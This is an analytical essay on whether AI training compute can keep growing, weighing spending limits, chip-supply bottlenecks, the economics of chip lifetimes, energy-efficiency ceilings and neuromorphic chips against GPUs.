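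Analysts already expect roughly flat spending after 2027. In Vanguard's figures, hyperscalers spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion in each of the next three years. But such forecasts deserve little confidence, since the consensus forecast for 2026 spending rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026).

The size of the economy is a firmer limit. Epoch estimates that investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. If that investment grew 70% a year while GDP stayed the same, it would reach almost 12% of GDP in four years. At 20% a year, it would take about twelve years to reach that share, and economic growth would keep the share lower.

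### The wait for new capacity

Even a company with enough money has to wait for its chips, and larger orders take longer. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of computation adds about a year to the time between planning an expansion and using it. A laboratory can rent up to about $30 million worth of computation almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion worth of chips takes about six months, and a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. At around $300 billion, manufacturers would have to build new chip factories, which takes four to five years.

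The delays accumulate if investors want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. In 2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computation, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion after a little more than five 2.2-fold steps, around 2030. Each step is about a third of a tenfold increase, so it lengthens the wait by about four months. The first step would take four months longer than before, the second eight months longer and the fifth about 20 months longer. These delays total about five years, which matches the delay Epoch expects, from around 2030 to around 2035.

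This may be too pessimistic. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, and Epoch concedes that lead times might grow only half as fast as it assumed. Investors may also commit to the next expansion before the last one has paid off. Amazon, for example, expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 despite its shortage of cash.

Lead times for factories, data centers and power would matter more if chips stopped improving. While chips are improving, a company can replace old ones with better ones in a building that already has power and cooling, and a factory can get more computation out of each wafer. Without those improvements, every increase in total computing power would require more wafers, more buildings and more electricity.

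### Nesov's slowdown and a reply

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, works out what happens if chips keep improving but spending levels off. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100 chips, the generation before the H100. Nesov expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with about 160 times as much computing power. At that rate, computing power grows 3.55-fold a year, with better price-performance contributing about 1.4-fold.

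The rest of the growth came from higher spending. A training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 if costs kept rising at the same rate, and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the first figure was barely plausible and the second probably impossible unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. If spending stopped rising, growth would fall to the 1.4-fold a year that comes from better chips. Training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but at that rate the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years.

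AI companies' revenue has grown quickly since Nesov wrote this. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Spending on training may therefore keep rising for longer than Nesov expected. But a single $770 billion system would cost more than Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest in 2026.

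One reader replied that it would be better to count chips than dollars. Growth in training compute is then the product of growth in three things: how much computation a square millimetre of silicon can do, how much silicon factories produce for AI, and what share of it goes into one training run. The share can't rise forever, but it can still rise somewhat, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute doesn't go to the leading laboratories. Once it stopped rising, the reader expected production to grow 1.3-fold a year and hardware to improve 1.2-fold. Training compute would then grow 1.56-fold a year, and a 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22.

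The commenter suspected that Nesov's estimate was lower partly because it kept profit margins fixed. If customers stopped increasing their spending, Nvidia would have to cut its prices, and the same money would buy more chips. Nesov answered that removing avoidable margins would save at most about 60% of a system's cost. That one-time saving equals less than three years of growth at 1.4-fold a year. Nesov later also allowed for some growth in spending and moved the date for the second 2,000-fold increase from about 2050 to 2045, which is close to the commenter's figure.

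Both estimates depend on chips continuing to improve. If price-performance rose only 10% a year and spending stayed flat, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 80 years. The commenter's 1.3-fold annual growth in production would produce the same increase in 29 years without any better chips, but if price-performance had stalled, spending would have to grow 1.3-fold a year too. With flat spending, the price of each chip would have to fall 23% a year, which would mean that price-performance was still improving.

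Spending and chip improvement also affect each other. Chipmakers fund research from their sales, and each new generation of manufacturing equipment costs more than the last. If customers stopped increasing their spending, chipmakers would have less reason to pay for the next generation. Flat spending and no chip improvement are therefore more likely to occur together than they would be if the two were independent.

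## Could more factories and longer-lived chips replace better chips?

If chips stopped improving, companies could still add computing capacity by making more chips each year or by using old ones for longer. Making more would help immediately if every supplier expanded. Using chips for longer would make almost no difference at first, but it would make a large difference after output levelled off.

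### What it takes to make more chips

TSMC makes the processor of an AI chip, called the logic die, on one of its most advanced wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the stacked memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC then joins the two, usually by a method called CoWoS, which mounts them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. ASML's EUV machines print the finest layers of the processor and of much of the memory. The finished chip needs a place in a data centre with enough electricity.

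| Part of the chain | Recent capacity | Plans | Time to expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 nm wafers | 3.2–3.5 million a year (2025) | Four more 3 nm factories by 2028 | 3–5 years, including ramp-up |
| EUV machines | About 70 a year, 250–300 in use | Just over 100 a year and about 700 in use by 2030 | Several years |
| CoWoS packaging | 130,000 wafers a month (end of 2026) | 260,000 by 2028 | 7–9 months for equipment |
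| HBM | $35 billion of sales (2025) | Shortage expected through 2027 | 2–3 years for a new factory |
| Power | Tens of gigawatts at AI data centres (late 2025) | – | 3–5 years for new power supply |

Packaging has been the easiest part of chip production to expand. Epoch AI puts TSMC's packaging capacity at about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 70,000 two years later. TSMC had planned to reach 110,000 by the end of 2026 but was on course to pass 130,000, according to 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). Equipment makers need seven to nine months to fill an order, according to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026).

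More packaging capacity doesn't produce more chips if something else runs short. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes packaging as the main bottleneck until early 2025 and memory after that. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) describes logic wafers as the tightest constraint by March 2026, with memory close behind.

Logic factories take much longer to set up than packaging lines. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output (Nenni, 2026, *TSMC to Elon Musk*). A factory that TSMC approved today would therefore reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031.

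TSMC is nevertheless building quickly. On its earnings call in October 2026, the company confirmed capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion for the year and said it had nearly 20 factories under construction. It normally stops adding capacity for a process once it reaches its target, but it is making an exception for 3 nm, with new factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. It is also converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips.

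That exception shows that TSMC will keep expanding production on an existing process if customers want enough of it. TSMC usually reserves its land in Taiwan for the newest process, so that production stays close to its research engineers. If progress stalled and there were no newer process to launch, TSMC could use that land and many of those engineers to make more of the same chips.

### How many chips the lithography machines allow

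Lithography sets a slower limit. Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a 2026 interview with the founder of SemiAnalysis, worked out how many EUV machines it takes to supply one gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Nvidia's Rubin chips:

- A gigawatt needs about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, and each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times. That makes 1.1 million exposures.
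- Memory and other chips bring the total to about 2 million.
- A machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time does about 590,000 exposures a year.

A gigawatt therefore takes about three and a half machines working for a year. Dylan Patel expects about 700 machines to be in use by 2030. If they made only AI chips and the memory for them, they could supply 200 gigawatts a year, ten times what he expected American data centres to add in 2026.

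His estimate is rough. ASML rates its standard machine at 220 wafers an hour, three times the speed he assumes, although difficult layers need more light and take longer. He also leaves out future speed improvements. His ceiling looks too low for both reasons, but some of the machines will still have to make chips for phones, computers and ordinary servers.

The number of machines in use would grow by about 20% a year between 2026 and 2030. After that, chip output could keep rising even if ASML's yearly deliveries stayed constant, because the machines last for many years. If ASML delivered 100 a year and none wore out, the total would rise from 700 in 2030 to 1,200 in 2035, enough for 70% more chips.

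### Taking capacity from phones and computers

AI companies can also get more chips by outbidding other buyers for existing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging, but only about 12% of its 3–5 nm wafers. If wafers had been the only limit, AI chip production could have grown eightfold without any new logic factories.

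Much of that room has since gone, at least at 3 nm. Chip designers moved their main AI products from 5 nm to 3 nm in 2026, and Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI took just under 60% of 3 nm output that year. They project a share of 86% in 2027. If AI then took the remaining 14% as well, its supply of 3 nm wafers would grow by only 16%. These shares aren't directly comparable with Epoch's 12%, because they leave out 5 nm and include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI data centres.

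Phones are the largest remaining source of chip-making capacity that could be shifted to AI. Chiam and colleagues expected phones to use 437,000 wafers of 3 nm logic in 2026. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that is enough for about 8 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year. TSMC's revenue suggests a similar limit. According to SemiAnalysis, smartphones fell from 46% of it in 2020 to 29% in 2025, and to 21% by the third quarter of 2026, when high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, made up 68%. Shifting the whole smartphone share to high-performance computing would increase the latter by less than a third.

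Memory offers a bit more. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in sales of phones, PCs and other consumer devices would free memory equal to nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand. But HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, so the same wafers would yield only about a quarter more HBM. Even if consumers stopped buying devices altogether, HBM production would only roughly double.

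A frozen design would also ease the memory shortage, because memory per chip would stop rising and all the additional HBM could go into additional chips. Much of the recent growth in HBM production has gone into giving each chip more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200.

Older factories could also make more AI chips. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested designing new ones for 7 nm plants, which can work without EUV machines. Dylan Patel thought this might happen if computation became valuable enough, but he expected the chips to perform worse than their FLOP/s would suggest. Each chip would do less, so a large model would have to be split across more of them, and it would slow down because data moves at least ten times faster within a chip than between chips. Converting old plants to a newer process, as TSMC is doing with 5 nm equipment, avoids this problem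 but requires new machines.

### How a frozen design could get cheaper

Even with a fixed design, price-performance could improve for a while if the same chip became cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that memory accounts for 63% of an AI chip's component cost, packaging 15%, logic 13–14% and everything else 9%. Cutting the cost of memory would therefore save far more than cutting the cost of logic by the same percentage.

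Manufacturers get better at making a product as they make more of it, mainly because fewer units turn out defective. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found in 1994 that memory makers' costs fell by about 20% each time their total output of a chip doubled. If annual output had been growing 2.5-fold a year and then stayed constant, total output would double twice in the next five years, and costs would fall by 36% at the historical rate.

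That is probably too optimistic for AI chips, because manufacturers already make some parts with few defects. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports that more than 98% of TSMC's packages work, so fewer defects could lower packaging costs by at most 2%. If the costs of memory and logic each fell by 20%, packaging by 2% and the rest by 10%, total component costs would fall by about 17%.

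Paid-off factories could save a little more. TSMC spreads the cost of its equipment over about five years as depreciation, and the equipment keeps working after that. In the third quarter of 2026 TSMC's gross margin was 66.4%, so making a wafer cost about a third of what customers paid for it. If half of that cost was depreciation, TSMC could charge a sixth less for wafers from a paid-off factory and earn the same profit. Logic and packaging are less than 30% of component costs, so this would save about 5% of those costs. The saving would last only until the equipment wore out, and it would not apply to new factories.

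TSMC may also keep the savings, because customers benefit from them only if they can buy from another manufacturer. Its 3 nm process was less profitable than the company average until 2026, about three years after it started earning revenue, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Nenni expects margins to rise further as 3 nm equipment reaches the five-year mark. TSMC said in its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that its margin rose to 62.3% partly because of lower costs.

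If chip progress stalled, Samsung and Intel would have time to catch up with TSMC. If competition cut TSMC's gross margin to 50%, its wafers and packaging would cost a third less. Chip designers' prices could fall even further, since Nvidia would have to cut its prices by about 60% to match the price-performance of Google's in-house chips.

| Source of saving | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Production experience | 17% of component costs |
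| Paid-off factories | 5% of component costs |
| TSMC's gross margin at 50% | 9% of component costs |
| HBM prices a fifth lower | 13% of component costs |
| Lower margins for chip designers | 60% of the chip's price |

If designers passed on all these savings, the same chip would cost about a quarter as much. This estimate is generous because it assumes strong competition at every stage. The fourfold gain would be a one-time improvement, equal to four or five years of progress at the long-run pace.

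During a shortage, prices can rise instead. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a possible increase for packaging that TSMC already makes almost without defects. Ordinary memory had also become about as profitable as HBM by early 2026, so Chiam and colleagues expected buyers to have to pay more for additional HBM. The savings in the table would come only after capacity caught up with demand.

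### When lifetimes start to matter

The compute stock changes in a simple way each year:

next year's stock = this year's stock − capacity that companies retire + new capacity

Companies have recently added so much new capacity that retiring old chips hardly affected the total. If purchases grew 2.5-fold every year, everything companies had ever bought would come to only 1.67 times this year's purchases, even if no chip ever failed. This year's and last year's purchases would make up 84% of that total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, leaves out retirements for this reason.

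The importance of lifetimes depends on how fast output is growing. The table gives the total stock as a multiple of this year's output:

| Chip lifetime | Output grows 2.5-fold a year | Output grows 20% a year | Constant output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.56 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 6 years | 1.66 | 4.0 | 6 |
| 12 years | 1.67 | 5.3 | 12 |

Doubling chips' lifetime from six to twelve years adds less than 1% to the stock of working chips when output grows 2.5-fold a year, and about a third when output grows 20% a year. When output is constant, the stock doubles, because it settles at annual output multiplied by lifetime.

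These gains take a long time to appear. In the earlier scenario, with flat spending, no better chips and six-year chip lives, the stock grows to 3.6 times its present size in five years and then stops growing. If chips lasted twelve years, the stock would be only slightly larger after five years, at 4.0 times, but would keep growing to 7.2 times after another six.

### Failure and obsolescence

Companies retire chips because they break or because newer ones are better value. A stall would remove only the second reason, so it matters which one has caused most retirements.

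The best-known public figures on chip failures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024. Over 54 days, Meta counted 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from their memory. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would cause an interruption each year. The share that fail permanently is probably lower, since some faults disappear after a reset or repair. But Meta's chips were fairly new, and older ones may fail more often because currents slowly move metal atoms out of a chip's wires, and repeated heating and cooling weakens its connections.

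If 9% of chips failed permanently each year, whatever their age, the average chip would last 11 years. With constant output, the stock would settle at 11 years' worth of production.

Chips usually stop being used for the most demanding work much sooner. Epoch AI measured the time from each leading AI chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, starting with Nvidia's V100. The median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. These chips still worked, and many went on to run finished models or train smaller ones. The 3.9 years therefore reflects how quickly better chips arrive, and it would lengthen if chip progress stalled.

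Companies' accounts reflect both kinds of ageing. Google writes off its servers over six years and Meta over five and a half. In 2025 Amazon cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five because technology, especially in AI, was changing faster. The investor Michael Burry has argued for three years or less. Dylan Patel describes the reasoning behind such short periods: if customers could buy as many new chips as they wanted, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would be worth about $1 an hour once Blackwell chips were plentiful and $0.70 once Rubin chips were. Without better chips to compete with, an old H100 would lose value only as it got closer to breaking.

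### What it costs to keep an old chip

Electricity is cheap compared with a new AI chip. A chip that draws one kilowatt all year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $700 at 8 cents each. Epoch AI estimates that servers, networking and cooling roughly double the power a data centre needs, which raises the bill to about $1,400 a year. That is about 4% of the H100's launch price of $34,000.

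Suppose the owner of such a chip is deciding whether to replace it. A new chip costs $5,700 a year with its price spread over six years, plus the same $1,400 for electricity, or about $7,100. The old chip is already paid for, so it costs only the $1,400 a year for electricity. Replacing it makes sense only if new chips do at least five times as much work for the same price and power.

When chips improve by 35% to 40% a year, old ones reach that point after about five years, close to the chip lifetimes that Google, Meta and Amazon use. If new chips were no better, the owner would save $5,700 a year by keeping the old one until it broke. Repairs, staff and floor space would reduce the saving, but they would have to cost four times as much as the electricity to cancel it. Repairs would also stay simple if the design stopped changing, because manufacturers would still be making the same parts.

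### Limited power and early failures

Keeping old chips is less attractive when a company can't get more electricity, because they use power that more efficient chips could use. Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, so a company whose data centre already uses all its power could roughly triple its capacity by replacing its A100s. If chips stopped getting cheaper for the work they do but kept getting more energy-efficient, companies in this position would still scrap working chips.

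Power was not the main constraint in early 2026. TSMC's C.C. Wei told investors that January that the shortage was of chips, according to the technology newsletter Stratechery. In October he said that TSMC's own staff had checked construction and power supply at American data centres and that their reports were good. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers could arrange large new power supplies within three to five years, and that the infrastructure would cost about 40% as much as the GPUs it served.

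A long stall would make power more of a problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 gigawatts a year. If world chip production settled at that level and chips lasted six years, the chips in use would need 312 gigawatts. If they lasted twelve years, they would need 624 gigawatts, more than the 477 gigawatts that American power stations produced on average in 2023.

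Early failures could keep the stock well below that. Nvidia released the H100 only in 2022, so nobody has run one for ten years, and newer chips draw more power and produce more heat. If 20% of chips failed each year, the stock would settle at five years' production, less than half the level implied by Meta's 9%. Owners could make their chips last longer by running them slower and cooler, but each chip would then do less computation per year.

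If electricity, rather than chip supply, limited how many chips could run, making chips last longer would not increase the number in use. With enough power for 50 million chips, companies would have to replace about 8 million a year if each lasted six years, but only about 4 million if each lasted twelve. They would then spend half as much on chips for the same amount of computation.

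## Do energy limits favour brain-like chips?

A data centre that can't get more electricity can compute more only by using less energy per operation. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, a fiftieth of what one AI chip draws, so some engineers think chips should work more like brains. Memory is a good argument for this, because many AI tasks spend most of their energy moving data, and the brain stores information where it processes it. But ordinary AI chips can be designed this way too, and brain-like chips' advantage on language models mostly disappears when many people share an ordinary chip.

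### Where the energy goes

The energy an operation uses depends mainly on where its inputs come from. The table gives rough figures for a 16-bit number in picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects the figures for arithmetic and for crossing the chip. The main-memory figures follow from the power and bandwidth listed for each type of memory in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026). Reading memory inside the chip takes roughly a hundredth as much energy as reading main memory, according to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

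| Step | Energy for 16 bits | Relative to the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | 0.15 pJ | 1 |
| Reading memory inside the chip | 0.5–5 pJ | 3–30 |
| Sending the number across the chip | 10 pJ | 64 |
| Reading high-bandwidth memory (HBM4) | 49 pJ | 330 |
| Reading an ordinary memory module (DDR5) | 470 pJ | 3,100 |

Arithmetic has become energy-efficient faster than ordinary memory has. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) reports that 32-bit arithmetic became almost three times as efficient between the 45 nm and 7 nm processes, while reading 64 bits from a standard memory module still took about 1,300 pJ. High-bandwidth memory uses less energy because it sits beside the processor and needs only short wires.

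A language model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has to read 16 gigabytes to write one token for one user. Reading that much from HBM4 memory takes 0.39 joules, while the 16 billion arithmetic operations take only 0.0024 joules. Serving many users at once divides the energy of reading among them. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured this on an H100 with a model of that size and found that the chip used 4.03 joules per token for one user, 0.29 for 16 users and 0.091 for 64. The one-user figure is far above 0.39 joules partly because the rest of the chip draws power while it waits for memory.

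AI chips account for 50–70% of a data centre's power, according to *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026). An H100 at full speed uses about 0.7 pJ per 16-bit operation, so the rest of the data centre adds 0.3 to 0.7 pJ. Much of that goes to ordinary processors and networking. In Google's data centres, cooling and electrical losses add only about a tenth to the computers' energy use, or roughly 0.1 pJ per operation.

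### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins, or about 27 °C, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT without the ln 2, but the slip doesn't affect their conclusions.) Ordinary logic routinely erases information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so you can't work out the inputs from an output of 0.

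Switching a gate in a real chip takes 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ joules, at least 30,000 times Landauer's limit. Some of that energy is needed for reliability. A chip holds a bit with an energy barrier, and each random thermal fluctuation has a probability of about e^(−E/kT) of pushing the bit over a barrier of height E. If the barrier were kT ln 2, that probability would be one half and the bit would be useless. With a barrier of 60 kT, almost 90 times Landauer's limit, the probability is about 1 in 10²⁶.

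A gate also has to charge the wires that carry its output, and an ordinary chip loses this energy as heat. Reversible circuits could in principle recover much of it, but engineers would have to redesign chips substantially to use them.

### A ceiling for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient ordinary digital chips could become if engineers optimised them for energy. They assumed 4-bit numbers and added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

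energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

| Symbol | Meaning | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Energy to switch one transistor | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Earlier estimates for reliable switches |
| N | Transistors switched, and wires charged | 30 to 3,000 | A minimal 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which a tenth switch at a time, but real chips have a lot of overhead |
| C | Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | Between a tenth of today's value and today's value |
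| L | Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | About five times the distance between transistor gates |
| V | Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Lower voltages would make leakage or errors too costly |

If every input is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, which allows roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew the inputs at random many times and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. This is lower because in most draws at least one of the two energies exceeds its midpoint, and the larger one makes up most of the total. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction.

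An H100 can do about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. Ho and colleagues' ceiling is for 4-bit operations, so to compare the two, they assumed that a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, because the size of simple multiplier circuits grows with the square of the number of bits. This gives a ceiling of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency.

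Nvidia rates its 2026 chip, Rubin, at 4 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit or 35 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second, and plans for 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100-megawatt data centre. That is 2,500 watts per chip, including its share of the power used by the rest of the data centre.

| Chip | Number format | Power counted | Operations per joule | Distance to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 16-bit | Chip only | 1.4 × 10¹² | 207 × |
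| Rubin (2026) | 16-bit | Whole data centre | 1.6 × 10¹² | 180 × |
| Rubin (2026) | 4-bit | Whole data centre | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 340 × |

The gap is larger for 4-bit arithmetic because Rubin does only about nine times as many 4-bit operations as 16-bit ones, rather than 16 times. Counting only the chip's power would narrow the gap. AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin* gives an unconfirmed figure of 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts per chip, which would put the 4-bit gap at about 240 to 310.

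Epoch AI reports that the energy efficiency of leading chips has improved by about 40% a year, but also that it doubles every 2.7 years, which is 29% a year. The slower rate fits the threefold gain from the A100 to the B200 over four years. A 200-fold improvement would take about 16 years at the faster rate and 21 at the slower one.

This is probably too optimistic if chip progress stalls. The shortest wires in the model would need transistor gates 2.5 nm apart, while imec expects gates to be 39 nm apart in 2038. A 2022 industry roadmap projected a gate spacing of 38 nm and a supply voltage of 0.6 volts for 2037, with no fall in capacitance. With those values and 300 wires per operation, the formula gives a ceiling of about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ 4-bit operations per joule, only 17 times what a Rubin data centre achieves. Chips would reach that ceiling in about 11 years at the slower rate.

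The estimate also covers only the short wires around the arithmetic circuits. It leaves out moving data to and from main memory, where brain-like designs could save the most energy.

### The brain's 20 watts

The brain's power consumption is fairly certain, but its number of operations per second isn't. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal perhaps 0.1 to 1 times per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. Nobody knows how many operations a computer would need to replace one signal. If it needs between 1 and 100, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reached this range in 2020 by a similar method. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* uses 10¹⁸.

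| Brain's operations per second | Operations per joule | Compared with a Rubin data centre (4-bit) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 1/28 |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 3.6 × |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 360 × |
| 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 3,600 × |

The brain could therefore be far more efficient than any chip Ho and colleagues think possible, or less efficient than one already on sale. The highest figures are generally estimates of the computation needed to simulate neurons in detail. An AI system only has to produce the same behaviour, which may take much less.

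Brains and computers can also be compared by what they produce, which avoids counting operations. Someone typing 40 words a minute takes about ten minutes to write 500 tokens, during which the brain uses 12,000 joules. An H100 shared by 64 users would use about 46 joules to generate 500 tokens with the 8-billion-parameter model. But that model is much less capable than a person, and the brain also moves the fingers and keeps the body alive. The brain does an impressive amount on 20 watts, but this is weak evidence about how much energy a particular chip could save by imitating it.

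### Spikes, local memory and analog circuits

Neuromorphic chips are designed to imitate networks of neurons. In the classic version, a neuron adds its inputs to a running total that slowly leaks away, and sends a brief signal called a spike when the total passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the total loses 10% at each step. An input of 0.6 raises the total from 0 to 0.6. If nothing arrives in the next step, the total falls to 0.54. Another input of 0.6 then brings it to 0.9 × 0.54 + 0.6 ≈ 1.09, so the neuron sends a spike and starts again from zero.

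A neuron that sends no spike causes no work for the neurons it connects to. If only 5% of neurons are active at a time, the chip can skip about 95% of the additions that a conventional chip would perform. Each neuron's state and connections also sit in memory beside the circuits that use them.

Intel's research chip Loihi 2 has 120 such cores, each of which can simulate up to 8,192 neurons. Its neurons can send whole numbers as well as simple spikes, but they send nothing when the value is zero. The largest Loihi 2 system, Hala Point, combines 1,152 chips and can simulate about a billion neurons.

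Loihi 2 is a digital chip. Analog in-memory chips save energy differently, by using the electrical properties of the circuit to do arithmetic. They store each weight as the conductance of a tiny device, or how easily current flows through it. Current equals voltage times conductance, so applying 0.2 volts to a device of 3 microsiemens and 0.1 volts to one of 5 microsiemens gives currents of 0.6 and 0.5 microamperes. If both flow into the same wire, they add up to 1.1 microamperes. The circuit has done two multiplications and an addition without fetching the weights from a separate memory.

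This works well for approximate arithmetic, but the devices are noisy, their conductances drift, and converting between analog and digital signals takes energy. An analog chip from IBM achieved up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule on speech recognition in 2023. That is close to what a Rubin data centre gets from 4-bit arithmetic. IBM's chip used a much older manufacturing process, but its figure leaves out the energy used by the rest of the computer.

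### What brain-like chips have achieved

| Chip | Task | Compared with | Energy advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | Learning to balance a pole | Ordinary processor | over 1,000 × |
| Loihi 2 | Writing text for one user | Similar-sized models on a small Nvidia computer | about 2 × |
| Loihi 2 | Reading a 16,000-token prompt | Same model on an H100 | 0.24 × |
| NorthPole | Recognising images | V100 | 25 × |
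| NorthPole | Recognising images | H100 | 5 × |
| NorthPole | Writing text | H100 with one user | 73 × |
| NorthPole | Writing text | H100 with 16 users | 9 × |
| NorthPole | Writing text | L4 with 64 users | 2.2 × |

The largest gain is on a tiny problem. In *All On-Board* (2026), Loihi 2 learned by trial and error to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. It drew about a six-hundredth of an ordinary processor's power and updated its weights 2.8 times as fast. This could be very useful in a small robot, but it is weak evidence about data centres, because the network was far too small to use a large chip's full capacity.

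In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's brain-like Loihi 2 chip. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1 times a constant, so the chip can add, subtract or skip an input instead of multiplying it. The model also keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier text instead of looking back over all of it. Abreu and colleagues estimated that it used 405 millijoules per token, about half of what two similar-sized models used on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a computer that draws at most 15 watts.

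This figure is an extrapolation from a preliminary implementation, and the model was weak, averaging 39.6% on six multiple-choice tests where random guessing would score about 33%. One of the models run on the Jetson belongs to the Qwen family, whose 500-million-parameter version scored 51.1%. The H100 overtook Loihi 2 when it could process a long prompt all at once. With 64 users, the H100 also used less than a quarter as much energy per token to run the 8-billion-parameter model as Loihi 2 used to run a model one twentieth the size.

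Hala Point's advantage on larger networks also looks modest. Intel said in 2024 that the system could do up to 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule on networks missing up to 90% of their connections. A Rubin data centre does about 7 trillion per joule on networks with all their connections.

IBM's NorthPole is less like a brain. It has no spiking neurons and runs ordinary pre-trained networks, but each of its 256 cores has its own memory. The Next Platform reports that it processed 25 times as many images per joule as Nvidia's V100, a chip of similar size made with a similar process. NAND Research (2023) reports only a fivefold advantage over the newer H100. NorthPole might regain some of that lead on a newer process, because it is a 12 nm chip and the H100 is a 4 nm chip.

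### Why the lead shrinks with more users

In *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (2024), Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on 16 NorthPole cards. Serving 28 users, NorthPole wrote 73 times as many tokens per joule as an H100 serving one user, but only 9 times as many as an H100 serving 16. Nvidia's low-power L4, serving 64 users, came within a factor of 2.2 of NorthPole.

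Even that comparison is biased towards NorthPole, which calculated with 4-bit numbers while the GPUs used 16-bit ones, because no suitable 4-bit software was available for them. Appuswamy and colleagues also assumed that each GPU drew the same power however many users it served, which may have understated the GPUs' efficiency. NorthPole's main strength was speed. It produced each user's next token in under a millisecond, while the L4 took 46 milliseconds. NorthPole was also efficient at that speed, whereas GPUs give up efficiency to respond faster.

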